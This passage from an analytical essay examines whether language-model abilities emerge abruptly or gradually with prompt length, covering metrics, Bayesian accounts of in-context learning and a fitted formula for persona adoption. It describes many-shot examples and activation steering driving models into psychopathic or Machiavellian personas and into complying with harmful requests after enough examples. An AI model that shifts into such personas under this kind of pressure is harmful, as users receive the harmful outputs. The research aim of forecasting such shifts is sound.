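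One remedy is a larger test, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for GPT-3, but at N = 0 it would take over 500 million questions to expect a single success. Counting correct tokens takes far fewer questions. The same 100 answers contain 500 tokens, of which about 9 would be right at N = 0, 60 at N = 20 and 250 at N = 40. An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can do better still by adding up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, which gives the chance of an exact match without sampling any answers.

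This last method also removes the assumption of independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. The probability of a fully correct answer is exactly the product of each token's probability given that the earlier ones were right. If getting the first digit right makes the others more likely to be right, exact match will be higher than p^5. In the extreme case where the tokens are all right or all wrong together, it equals p. At N = 60, exact match could be anywhere between 53% and 88%, depending on how strongly errors in different tokens are correlated.

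### The premise that does not carry over

The table assumes that the log-odds rise smoothly with N, which a study of context length has to test. For model size, Schaeffer and colleagues could appeal to scaling laws, the repeated finding that a network's average loss falls as a power of its size, training data or computing budget. These laws do not describe how the probability of one particular answer changes as a fixed model is given more examples. A single sentence in the prompt can shift that probability a great deal at once, and a shift may also come from a reorganization inside the network.

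A second model could have log-odds of −4 up to N = 39 and +4 from N = 41 on. Like the first model, it has the wrong argmax at N = 0 and 20 and the right one at N = 60 and 80, and its exact-match score on a 100-question test is zero at N = 0 and 20. At N = 20, however, the right token has a probability of 11.9% in the first model and 1.8% in the second, so anyone who records that probability can tell the models apart well before either starts to answer correctly.

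A jump in a thresholded score is therefore weak evidence that the model changed abruptly, but a researcher who claims the change was gradual still needs to have measured the underlying probability.

### Tipping points under continuous metrics

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted performance against training loss instead of size. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

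For the two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the measurement with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both began to improve at the same loss as in the original measurement. Their Brier score adds up squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives each option 25% always scores 0.75, while a model that always puts everything on option A scores 1.5 on average. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, yet moving from the second behavior to the first halves the score. Du and colleagues therefore count only values below 0.75 as progress. They suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth improvement in the smaller models'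 scores did not reflect improvement at the tasks.

This is a serious objection to step 4 of the argument. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) concludes that one has to check how a metric's values compare with the baseline for the task, as well as whether the metric is continuous. A plateau at 25% is also harder to attribute to the metric than one at zero. If a model divides its probability evenly among four options, the correct one has log-odds of about −1.1. The sigmoid still has three quarters of its maximum slope at that point, so any real gain in log-odds should be visible.

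But Du and colleagues found that the slope changes at a loss of 2.2, and that performance then climbs gradually as loss falls further. The climb would look even slower plotted against the amount of training text on a linear scale, because each further reduction in loss takes more text than the one before. Their result is good evidence that the slope can change during training even without a discontinuous score, but not that an ability arrives all at once.

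Other work on training suggests the same. Hong and Hong chose continuous measures, such as average word length and a statistical distance between distributions, to avoid the metric problem, and report that several of them shifted together when their small model began to write whole words. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when a continuous error score replaced exact match, separate training runs still fell into two clusters, good and bad.

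None of these experiments lengthened the prompt of a fixed model, so they don't test whether behavior has tipping points in N. The warning about baselines still applies, perhaps more strongly, because worked examples teach a model the format of the answers as well as the task. Suppose that, with no examples, a model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 2% and spreads the rest over other words. After ten examples it has learned to answer with a letter, and gives each one 24%. The log-odds of the correct letter against everything else have risen smoothly from −3.9 to −1.2, a large gain. But its log-odds against the other three letters have stayed at −1.1, so the model is still guessing. Du and colleagues make a similar complaint about a study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, which scored models by the probability they gave the correct option. The incorrect options had also been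 growing more probable, and the probabilities of correct and incorrect options separated only at the end of training.

### Any rising curve can be made straight

Finding a metric under which a change looks smooth proves very little, because any score that rises with N, however unevenly, can be rescaled to plot as a straight line. The rescaling relabels the lowest value as 1, the next as 2, and so on. If accuracy runs 1%, 2%, 97%, 98% over four successive examples, the new scale runs 1, 2, 3, 4. This is a legitimate metric in the sense that better performance always gets a higher number. A suitable cutoff can likewise turn a straight line into a step, so finding a metric under which a change looks sharp also proves very little.

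*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) concludes from this that metrics can't settle the matter, because some may not register a new capability and an abrupt change in a metric does not by itself show that there is one. On this view, the only real test is to look at what has changed in the network's learned representations. That may be too pessimistic about metrics, and it may also overrate representations, since measuring how far a set of vectors has moved requires a choice of scale too. A distance can be squared or passed through a logarithm, just as a probability can.

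The objection does establish that a researcher needs a reason for preferring one scale, ideally one that does not depend on the curve in question. Schaeffer and colleagues have fairly good support for their choices, because edit distance and the Brier score both existed long before the dispute, so nobody designed them to flatten these curves. The case for log-odds is stronger than for either, because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale.

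A researcher could test a scale by choosing it with one group of tasks and then plotting a second group on it. Some scale will straighten any single curve, but the same scale usually won't straighten a curve with a different shape. If the second group's curves are also straight, the scale has captured something about how the model responds to examples. If most are straight but one has a sharp corner, that corner needs an explanation.

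### The score that matters in use

Even if the arithmetic is correct, it may not be reassuring. A five-digit door code with one wrong digit does not open the door, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run. For someone relying on the answer, exact match is the natural measure, and the average number of wrong digits matters little. If a model's answers go from useless to reliable between 40 and 80 examples, its usefulness has changed quickly, even if the log-odds changed gradually. The same applies to a harmful request that a model refuses after 40 examples and carries out after 80. Schaeffer and colleagues concede part of this, saying that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no study of whether people's own judgments have thresholds.

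The second part of the objection is that researchers tend to look for the smooth metric after they have seen the jump, when they know which ability to examine and what a correct answer looks like. Someone trying to predict a jump knows neither. Finding a smooth metric afterward therefore doesn't make the change predictable, and unpredictability was half of what made emergent abilities worrying.

The thresholded score is the right measure of whether users will experience a sudden change. But a sudden change in how useful the answers are is not evidence that the model's internal state changed suddenly, since a gradual change can have sudden consequences.

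The point about hindsight is harder to answer, but it depends partly on what researchers record. In the worked example, a tester who measured log-odds of −4 at N = 0 and −2 at N = 20 could draw a line through them and predict that the argmax flips at N = 40 and that exact match reaches 50% at N = 59, even though every test score so far was zero. An error of 0.3 in the second measurement could move the predicted flip to as early as N = 35 or as late as N = 47. The forecast also assumes that the line stays straight and that the tester thought of the behavior in advance. Testers can make such forecasts for a known risk, such as compliance with a specific harmful request, but they have no log-odds to extrapolate for a behavior nobody has thought to look for.

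Searching widely for sudden changes can produce false positives. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, and a few may look abrupt by chance. The same can happen when researchers test many prompts, behaviors and models at many context lengths, so they should repeat any striking result with fresh examples before trying to explain it.

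### The debate in 2026

Reviews published in 2026 do not settle whether these jumps are real or effects of measurement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both the original definition of emergent abilities and the argument about metrics, and describes the suddenness as contested. Barez and colleagues recommend using continuous metrics to check whether a reported transition is robust, but they regard it as an open question which transitions in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. That question remains open partly because, according to Berti and colleagues, nobody has yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for an internal mechanism that would explain them.

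Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, treats real discontinuities and measurement effects as compatible explanations. A model may gradually acquire several prerequisites, combine them into a new mechanism, and then be tested on a benchmark that reports only pass or fail. Zhao defines an ability relative to a chosen metric, a set of questions and a quantity that varies, such as context length.

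Zhao also describes how mixing questions of different difficulty can produce a jump. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. If accuracy on the easy ones falls from 80% to 60% while accuracy on the hard ones rises from 20% to 40%, the overall score stays at 50%. Once accuracy on the easy questions stops falling, the overall score starts to rise, as though learning had just begun. Longer prompts could well have this effect, for instance if extra examples distract a model from questions it could already answer.

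Before accepting a claim of emergence, Zhao would replace exact match with a continuous score, separate the questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, and look for internal quantities that change before the visible jump. Zhao also recommends removing the worked examples from the prompt to see whether the ability depends on them. In a study of context length, the examples are what varies, so the nearest equivalent is to replace them with the same number of tokens of unrelated text. If the behavior still changes at the same N, the cause is the prompt's length, not what the examples teach.

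## Evidence that adds up gradually and tips behavior quickly

The exact-match calculation assumed that log-odds rise linearly with the number of examples. One theory of in-context learning gives a reason to expect something close to that. In this theory, the prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is completing, and each example slightly shifts the odds between rival hypotheses.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) set out the theory for language models. Training text has hidden properties, which the paper calls latent concepts, that influence what comes next. A concept might be a topic, a task or the character of the writer. As a model reads a prompt, some concepts become more probable and others less. Its prediction is an average of the predictions it would make under each concept, weighted by those probabilities.

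### Prior, evidence and log-odds

The simplest case has two concepts. Let c be the hypothesis that the speaker in the text is a narcissist, c' the hypothesis that the speaker is not, and x the prompt so far. Bayes' rule gives

P(c|x) = P(x|c) P(c) / P(x) and P(c'|x) = P(x|c') P(c') / P(x)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

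ln [P(c|x) / P(c'|x)] = ln [P(c) / P(c')] + ln [P(x|c) / P(x|c')]

The posterior log-odds of c over c' equal the prior log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio. The prior log-odds measure how much more probable c is than c' before any examples. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better c predicts the examples than c' does. If the examples are independent given the concept, this ratio is a sum with one term per example.

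As with the lines from the joking writer, an example adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever their starting value. Log-odds are a principled scale because the choice follows from Bayes' rule and can be made before anyone has seen a curve. If the examples are uniform but the log-odds don't change linearly with their number, either the examples repeat one another's information or the model has changed how much information it takes from each.

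*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this scale to track models as they read one piece of evidence after another. It reports the change in log-odds from their starting value in decibans, where a tenfold change in the odds equals 10 decibans. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, this change equals the log-likelihood ratio of all the evidence read so far. For a real model, a large change may also be an indiscriminate overreaction, so the size of the change doesn't show whether it was justified.

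*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* calculates exactly how quickly an ideal Bayesian predictor can identify the correct task among three from independent examples. In the setting where one example in four, on average, distinguishes the correct task from the other two, the average probability left on the wrong tasks falls from about 50% after one example to about one in 100 million after 64, even though the evidence grows only in proportion to the number of examples. A language model may perform much worse than this ideal predictor.

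### A formula for context and steering

In a paper revised in March 2026, Bigelow and colleagues turn the two-hypothesis account into a formula they can fit to real models. They build the formula in three steps.

They first assume that a concept loses log-likelihood in proportion to the number of example answers that contradict it, a rule they take from research on how people learn concepts. Every example answer in their persona prompts fits the persona, so c loses nothing and c' loses the same amount each time. The log-likelihood ratio would then grow in proportion to N.

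The second step slows this growth, because earlier studies had found that models gain less from later examples. Suppose the model's loss on the nth example, above the lowest level it can reach, is A/n^α. Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

A N^(1−α) / (1−α) = γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues use this sum as the log-likelihood ratio. They took the discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which gives a Bayesian account of how small transformers shift during training between memorizing the tasks they have seen and generalizing to new ones.

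The third step adds activation steering. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's representations, and that the position along this direction gives the log-odds of the concept. Adding the direction with strength m then shifts the log-odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. A shift that does not depend on the prompt has the same effect as a different starting point, so they interpret steering as a change in the prior. The full formula is

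log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α), with p = sigmoid(log-odds)

Some equations in the paper have the opposite sign because its derivation uses a mirrored sigmoid. The quantities have these meanings:

- m is the steering strength, which the experimenter chooses. Negative values steer away from the behavior.
- a is the change in log-odds for each unit of steering.
- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. It is strongly negative for a behavior that the model normally avoids.
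- γ sets how much evidence the examples carry.
- α sets how quickly later examples lose value. At α = 0, every example counts equally.

The transition point N* is where the two hypotheses are equally probable, so the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is positive, the behavior is already the more likely one with no examples, and there is no transition to find.

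### How well the formula fits

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. Bigelow and colleagues chose five persona questionnaires: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 statements, and the model must say whether it would make each one. The answer that fits the persona is Yes for half the statements and No for the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by repeating Yes.

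They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 in 25 steps and tested each number at a range of steering strengths. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and recorded the probabilities of Yes and No. They used the usual steering direction, a difference between average activations. They then fitted a, b, γ and α for each questionnaire, leaving out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicting the results at the strengths left out.

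They ran the same procedure on two other models of similar size, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and on a task in which the labels Positive, Neutral and Negative had swapped meanings. They also tried personas the model already tends to adopt, such as one interested in science.

| Model and task | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with held-out N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
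| Qwen-2.5-7B, personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, personas with a high prior | 0.87 | – |

The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the swapped labels required many more. The formula can fit both results by adjusting its parameters, but it did not predict either in advance.

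The correlations for whole sets of probabilities are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the probabilities are close to 100%, because the models adopt these personas early and keep them, and almost any S-shaped surface would correlate strongly with such data. The correlations for N* are better evidence because they test where the switch happens. But the held-out data differ from the fitted data only in steering strength. Every fit included prompts of all lengths up to 128 examples, so these tests don't show that measurements at 10 examples can predict a switch at 100.

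In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) ran that kind of forecast on small models they had trained on artificial data. They fitted four kinds of curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve had an average error of about 5% of the mean probability, compared with 6% for a power law, 8% for a logistic curve and 11% for a bounded power law. This is encouraging for forecasting, although a Bayesian curve should do best on artificial data with known hidden concepts.

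### A worked example

With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log-odds are b + √N. The table compares two values of b.

| N | Log-odds, b = −6 | p, b = −6 | Log-odds, b = −12 | p, b = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | −6 | 0.25% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 144 | 6 | 99.8% | 0 | 50% |
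| 196 | 8 | 99.97% | 2 | 88.1% |

With b = −6, N* is 36, and the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67 examples. With b = −12, N* is 144, and the same rise happens between about 96 and 202 examples. Someone who tested the second model with up to 64 examples would see the behavior less than 2% of the time and might conclude that the examples had no effect, even though the log-odds would already be two thirds of the way to zero.

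Examples near the transition add less to the log-odds than early ones. The first example adds 1, the 36th adds 0.08 and the 144th adds 0.04. In the second model, the behavior therefore changes most visibly when the log-odds are rising slowly.

Steering moves the transition point. Suppose a = 2 and b = −6. Steering with m = 1 raises the starting log-odds to −4 and lowers N* from 36 to 16, while m = −1 lowers the starting log-odds to −8 and raises N* to 64. With the prompt held at 36 examples, moving m from −1 to 1 would raise the probability from 12% to 88%. Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern in their models. On a plot of N against m, a narrow boundary separates a region where the persona dominates from one where it is nearly absent. Near that boundary, a small change in either quantity can flip the behavior.

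### Why a stronger prior gives a sharper switch

The second model in the table seems to switch more sharply, with a transition width of 73% of N*, compared with 146% for the first. The general relationship follows from the formula, although Bigelow and colleagues do not derive it.

Write u for N^(1−α), so that the unsteered log-odds are b + γu, a straight line in u. A probability of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.197 and a probability of 90% to +2.197. For b below −2.197, the line reaches these values at

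u₁₀ = (|b| − 2.197)/γ and u₉₀ = (|b| + 2.197)/γ

The width in u is the difference, 4.39/γ. The transition point in u is |b|/γ. Dividing one by the other cancels γ:

relative width, measured in N^(1−α) = 4.39/|b|

This gives 0.73 for b = −6 and 0.37 for b = −12. Converting back to N multiplies the ratio by about 1/(1−α) when the prior is strong, and by exactly 2 when α = 0.5, which gives the 146% and 73% above. With steering, |a·m + b| replaces |b|.

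More informative examples make the transition happen earlier, but they don't change its width relative to N*. A stronger prior against the behavior does reduce that relative width. The only difference in that case is that the model starts further from the switch, so a transition that sharpens relative to N* is not evidence that anything inside the model has reorganized.

The second model's transition is sharper only relative to N*. Measured in examples, it is twice as wide, at about 105 examples instead of 53, and at N* the probability rises by 1 percentage point per example instead of 2. The second curve therefore looks steeper on a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios, but gentler on a linear axis.

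The result also weakens the test for a sharp threshold, under which the relative width must shrink toward zero as the system grows. Suppose the correct pattern is one of K equally likely patterns at the start, and the examples count equally against all the others. The prior log-odds b are then −ln(K − 1), or about −6 for K = 400 and −12 for K = 160,000. The relative width, 4.39/|b|, falls slowly toward zero as K grows, so accumulation of evidence alone would pass the test.

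Two other checks are more informative. The first is whether the log-odds ever bend upward as N grows. With α between 0 and 1, the formula allows them to rise steadily or slow down but never speed up, so an upward bend would contradict it if the examples are uniform and the axis is ordinary. The second check compares the observed width of the switch with the width that b implies. If a model's log-odds start at −6 and the relative width in N^(1−α) is 0.1 instead of 0.73, the log-odds must be rising about 11 times as fast, per unit of N^(1−α), during the switch as they did on average before it. Steady accumulation alone would not explain that. Both checks need the log-odds at small N, where the behavior is rare, and the second also needs an estimate of α made independently of the jump.

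### Does steering really shift the prior?

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the a·m term. It shows that, in a simplified model of a network, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the steering strength, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change in proportion to the strength, as the formula requires.

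In real models, this holds only over a limited range. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found the expected S-shaped response for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilism questionnaires. Beyond some strength, the answers drifted toward 50%, even after many examples of the persona. A real change in the prior would push the probability toward 0 or 100%, so steering that strong is probably damaging the model's computation. Steering also worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which builds on the formula, applies it only in a local range where prompting and steering have predictable effects.

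Measuring only two answers may also make steering look cleaner than it is, because side effects can't show up in a shift between Yes and No. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examined a task with many possible answers. Llama-3.2-1B was given long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one came close to the true distribution. The model's representations for different averages lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 toward 700 moved the predictions to 500 but spread them far too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to the correct value.

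*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar side effect with emotions in stories, where steering toward sadness also changed how strongly the model's outputs indicated anger. "Steering shifts the prior" therefore summarizes well how moderate steering affects a choice between two answers, but it is a poor general description of what steering does inside a model. If this claim about steering is wrong, the rest of the account can still be right, because the formula with m = 0 does not depend on steering.

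### Are the updates Bayesian?

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. The softmax over two options is a sigmoid function of the difference between their logits, so any process that steadily widens that difference will produce the same curve. Attention heads that copy answers from similar examples might widen it without representing a hypothesis about the speaker.

The curve comparison by Arora and colleagues calls for the same caution. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.160 for a logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.164 for a bounded power law and 0.168 for a power law. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but do not claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian.

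The exponent α makes the formula still more flexible, but it does not come from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner given independent examples that each carry the same evidence would have α = 0, as in the exact calculation above. A positive α might mean that the examples convey overlapping information, which is how *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) explains it when applying the same equation to words from a hidden graph. It might also mean that the model uses later examples poorly. Fitting the formula does not show which explanation is correct.

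*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests Bayes' rule directly instead of examining the shape of a curve. In one example, a model assigns probabilities to Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the speaker's favorite author, before and after the speaker says they prefer reading social observers. In separate runs, the model assigns a probability to that remark given each favorite author. Under Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds between the two authors should equal the log-likelihood ratio from the separate runs.

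Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the two was 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models generally had higher correlations. But the slope was only 0.46, so the log-odds moved less than half as far as the model's own likelihoods implied. All the models tested were base models of modest size, and all had slopes below 1. Imran and colleagues suspect that part of the shortfall comes from using remarks that were much less probable than the authors' names.

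A uniform shortfall hardly affects the shape of a transition. If a model gives every example 46% of its proper weight, γ is smaller and N* is larger, but the log-odds still rise gradually and the relative width is unchanged. The scatter matters more. Llama's log-odds moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons, so the smooth formula poorly predicts the effect of any single piece of evidence.

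Other tests check whether a model's predictions stay consistent when it extends a series of coin flips with flips of its own. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's predictions should not drift on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave several models 50 flips. Most passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The models they tested, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

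*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that language models are not exactly Bayesian, because reordering independent examples changes their predictions when it should not. The paper measures how much worse this failure makes the predictions. After 256 random binary digits, and with a small correction to rule out extreme values, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.020 bits per digit higher than that of an exact Bayesian predictor. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.011 bits. The model's predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a rule that repeats the observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

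These models therefore do not perform exact Bayesian updating, though it can approximate their average predictions well on simple tasks. Fast switches can be explained without exact updating, as long as the log-odds rise gradually with more examples. The persona experiments support this gradual rise fairly well for a choice between two concepts. Even the sentiment task, which had three labels, compared only the swapped meanings with the normal ones. With many plausible concepts, one could gain on another and then lose to a third, so the log-odds between any two of them would not describe the whole change.

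### A fast change without an internal jump

The account supports a position between treating a switch as a real jump and treating it as an effect of measurement. The log-odds move gradually, but behavior changes quickly and predictably. The change in behavior is real because the probabilities themselves rise from near zero to near one, without any exact-match score or cutoff. The softmax that produces these probabilities is part of the model and can't be replaced like a misleading score, and users receive answers drawn from those probabilities.

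A Bayesian account can also allow a real jump. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) distinguishes averaging over hypotheses from selecting one. An averaging model weights each hypothesis by its probability, so its answers shift gradually in log-odds. A selecting model acts only on the most probable hypothesis, so its answer probabilities would stay flat until N* and then jump, even if its internal evidence accumulated just as smoothly.

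As a single prompt grows, a selecting model would show a step in the log-odds of its answer, while an averaging model would not. The persona curves look like averaging, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted them to averages over 100 prompts, and steps at different values of N in individual prompts can average to a smooth curve.

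## Single contexts and averages over many contexts

Like the persona curves, most curves of behavior against context length are averages over many prompts, so they can hide steps in single contexts.

Suppose that the new behavior is impossible in a given context until it contains s examples and certain from then on, and that s differs between contexts. At length N, the average probability is then the share of contexts whose switch point s is no greater than N. In other words, the average curve is the cumulative distribution of the switch points. If these follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one) with center μ and scale k, the average is

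P(N) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(N − μ)/k))

A model whose log-odds rose by 1/k with each example in every context would produce exactly the same sigmoid. With μ = 40 and k = 10, this sigmoid matches the earlier example, in which the log-odds start at −4 and rise by 0.1 with each example. Ten contexts at evenly spaced percentiles of this distribution would switch at about 11, 23, 29, 34, 38, 42, 46, 51, 57 and 69 examples.

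| N | Contexts that have switched | Average of the ten steps | Probability in every context if all rise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 11.9% |
| 30 | 3 | 30% | 26.9% |
| 40 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 7 | 70% | 73.1% |
| 60 | 9 | 90% | 88.1% |
| 80 | 10 | 100% | 98.2% |

With thousands of contexts, the last two columns would be practically identical, so a gradual average is compatible with either account. A sharp average, however, is good evidence about single contexts. If an average climbs from 10% to 90% within three examples, the probability in individual contexts must have risen by an average of 80 percentage points over those same three examples, so most contexts switched sharply and at nearly the same length.

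Psychologists met this problem long ago in learning curves. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces criticism of group averages to the 1930s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* credits William Estes with pointing out in 1956 that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) reexamined the records of individual pigeons, rats, rabbits and mice. They found that most animals went abruptly from untrained to trained behavior, and concluded that the smooth group curve was an artifact of averaging.

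But individual curves are not always steps. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to individual rats' trial-by-trial responses and found that responding often started late but then increased fairly gradually. For each rat, an equally good fit came from a model in which a hidden quantity grows from the first trial and the rat responds once that quantity passes a threshold.

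### The spread test

Steps and gradual rises that share an average differ in how much the contexts disagree with one another at a given length. Let p_i be the model's own probability of the new behavior in context i, and P the average over contexts. The variance across contexts is

variance = mean(p_i²) − P²

Because every p_i lies between 0 and 1, p_i² is never larger than p_i. The variance therefore cannot exceed P − P², or P(1 − P), and it reaches that maximum only if every p_i is exactly 0 or 1. Dividing by the maximum gives a measure of spread that runs from 0 to 1:

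S = variance / (P(1 − P))

At N*, where P is 50%, the largest possible variance is 0.25. If the probability rises gradually and identically in every context, it is 50% in each of them at N*, and S is 0. If half the contexts have switched from 0% to 100%, S is 1. If the switch is from 5% to 95%, S is 0.81.

The test requires the model's probabilities. If an experimenter samples one Yes or No from each context, about half the answers at N* will be Yes and their variance will be P(1 − P) under either account. Greedy decoding is worse because it makes the change look like a step in every context. An experimenter without access to the probabilities would have to sample each context repeatedly. At N*, two answers from the same context would agree half the time if the probability of Yes rises together in all contexts, and every time if each context has either already switched or not.

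A small S at N*, together with a gradual average, rules out steps at scattered lengths. But a large S can also arise without steps, when contexts rise gradually at different rates. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 in every context, and each example adds 0.05 in half the contexts and 0.15 in the other half. At N = 40, the log-odds are −2 and +2, the probabilities are 11.9% and 88.1%, and S is 0.58. Yet both groups change gradually, with transition widths of 88 and 29 examples.

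Uneven examples have a similar effect. If each example adds 0.1 to the log-odds on average, varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the log-odds after 40 examples will vary between contexts with a standard deviation of 1.9. About a third of contexts will have probabilities below 13% or above 87%, although all are accumulating the same kind of evidence.

When S is large, the experimenter therefore has to look at single trajectories, adding examples to the prompt one at a time while keeping the earlier ones, and recording the log-odds for the same final question after each addition. In the case with ten contexts, the average has a transition width of 44 examples. A width of one or two in a single trajectory would point to a step, and a width near 44 would point to gradual accumulation.

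### Evidence from single contexts

The persona experiments do not provide such trajectories. Bigelow and colleagues drew new sequences and random final questions for every combination of length and steering strength, then fitted their formula to 725 averages for each model and questionnaire. They say they aimed to describe behavior across a population of contexts, and they acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data. They compare this to findings that people's judgments can be close to optimal in aggregate even when individual judgments are not.

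That comparison suggests that individual contexts scatter around a gradual rise, but abrupt steps at different points in different contexts would also produce a better fit to the averages than to the raw data. The spread test could be applied to the 100 probabilities behind each average, although some of their spread would come from differences between the final questions. Separating the two explanations would require a rerun that keeps the final question the same and extends the same sequences one example at a time.

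*BayesBench* (2026) shows a model 100 coin flips, one at a time, and after each flip records the probability the model gives to heads on the next one. The predictions for coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time usually move apart as the flips accumulate, more clearly in larger models. An ideal estimator would also change gradually, because it would give heads a probability of (1 + heads so far)/(2 + flips so far), which the hundredth flip can move by no more than 1 percentage point. A gradual curve on this task therefore doesn't show how a model moves between two rival hypotheses. In a better test, the prompt would state that the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. Each head would then add ln 3, about 1.1, to the log-odds of the 75% hypothesis, and a model that acts only on the more probable hypothesis would jump between predictions of 25% and 75%.

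There is also evidence of sudden change within a single text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined individual answers written by GPT-3.5. At each token position, they tried the most probable tokens, had the model finish the answer many times, and recorded how often it reached each final answer. For a question about an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

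To look for such changes systematically, they measured how far the distribution of final answers had moved from its starting point and fitted straight segments to that distance. They counted a sequence as having a change point if the evidence for at least one break was more than 9 times as strong as the evidence for none. Many sequences from seven kinds of task met this threshold. The test is fairly lenient, because a single straight line also fits a smooth S-shaped curve badly. The collapse at the 34th token is much more convincing, but its cause may be equally abrupt, since one word can commit a text to a particular person or date.

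### The dispute over single neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for a decade over whether averages that change gradually hide abrupt steps in single trials. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of neurons in an area of the parietal cortex ramps up or down before the monkey responds. Many researchers thought this ramp reflected the accumulation of evidence toward a decision. *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 neurons. In one, the firing rate drifts noisily toward a bound, and in the other it jumps once, at a random time, to a high or low level.

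The step model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better than the ramp model did. Both models reproduced the average firing rate well, with the step model accounting for 94% of its variation and the ramp model for 78%. They differed more on the variance across trials, where the step model had an R² of 0.40 and the ramp model −0.49, which is worse than predicting a constant. As with the spread test, averaging removed information that was present in the differences between trials.

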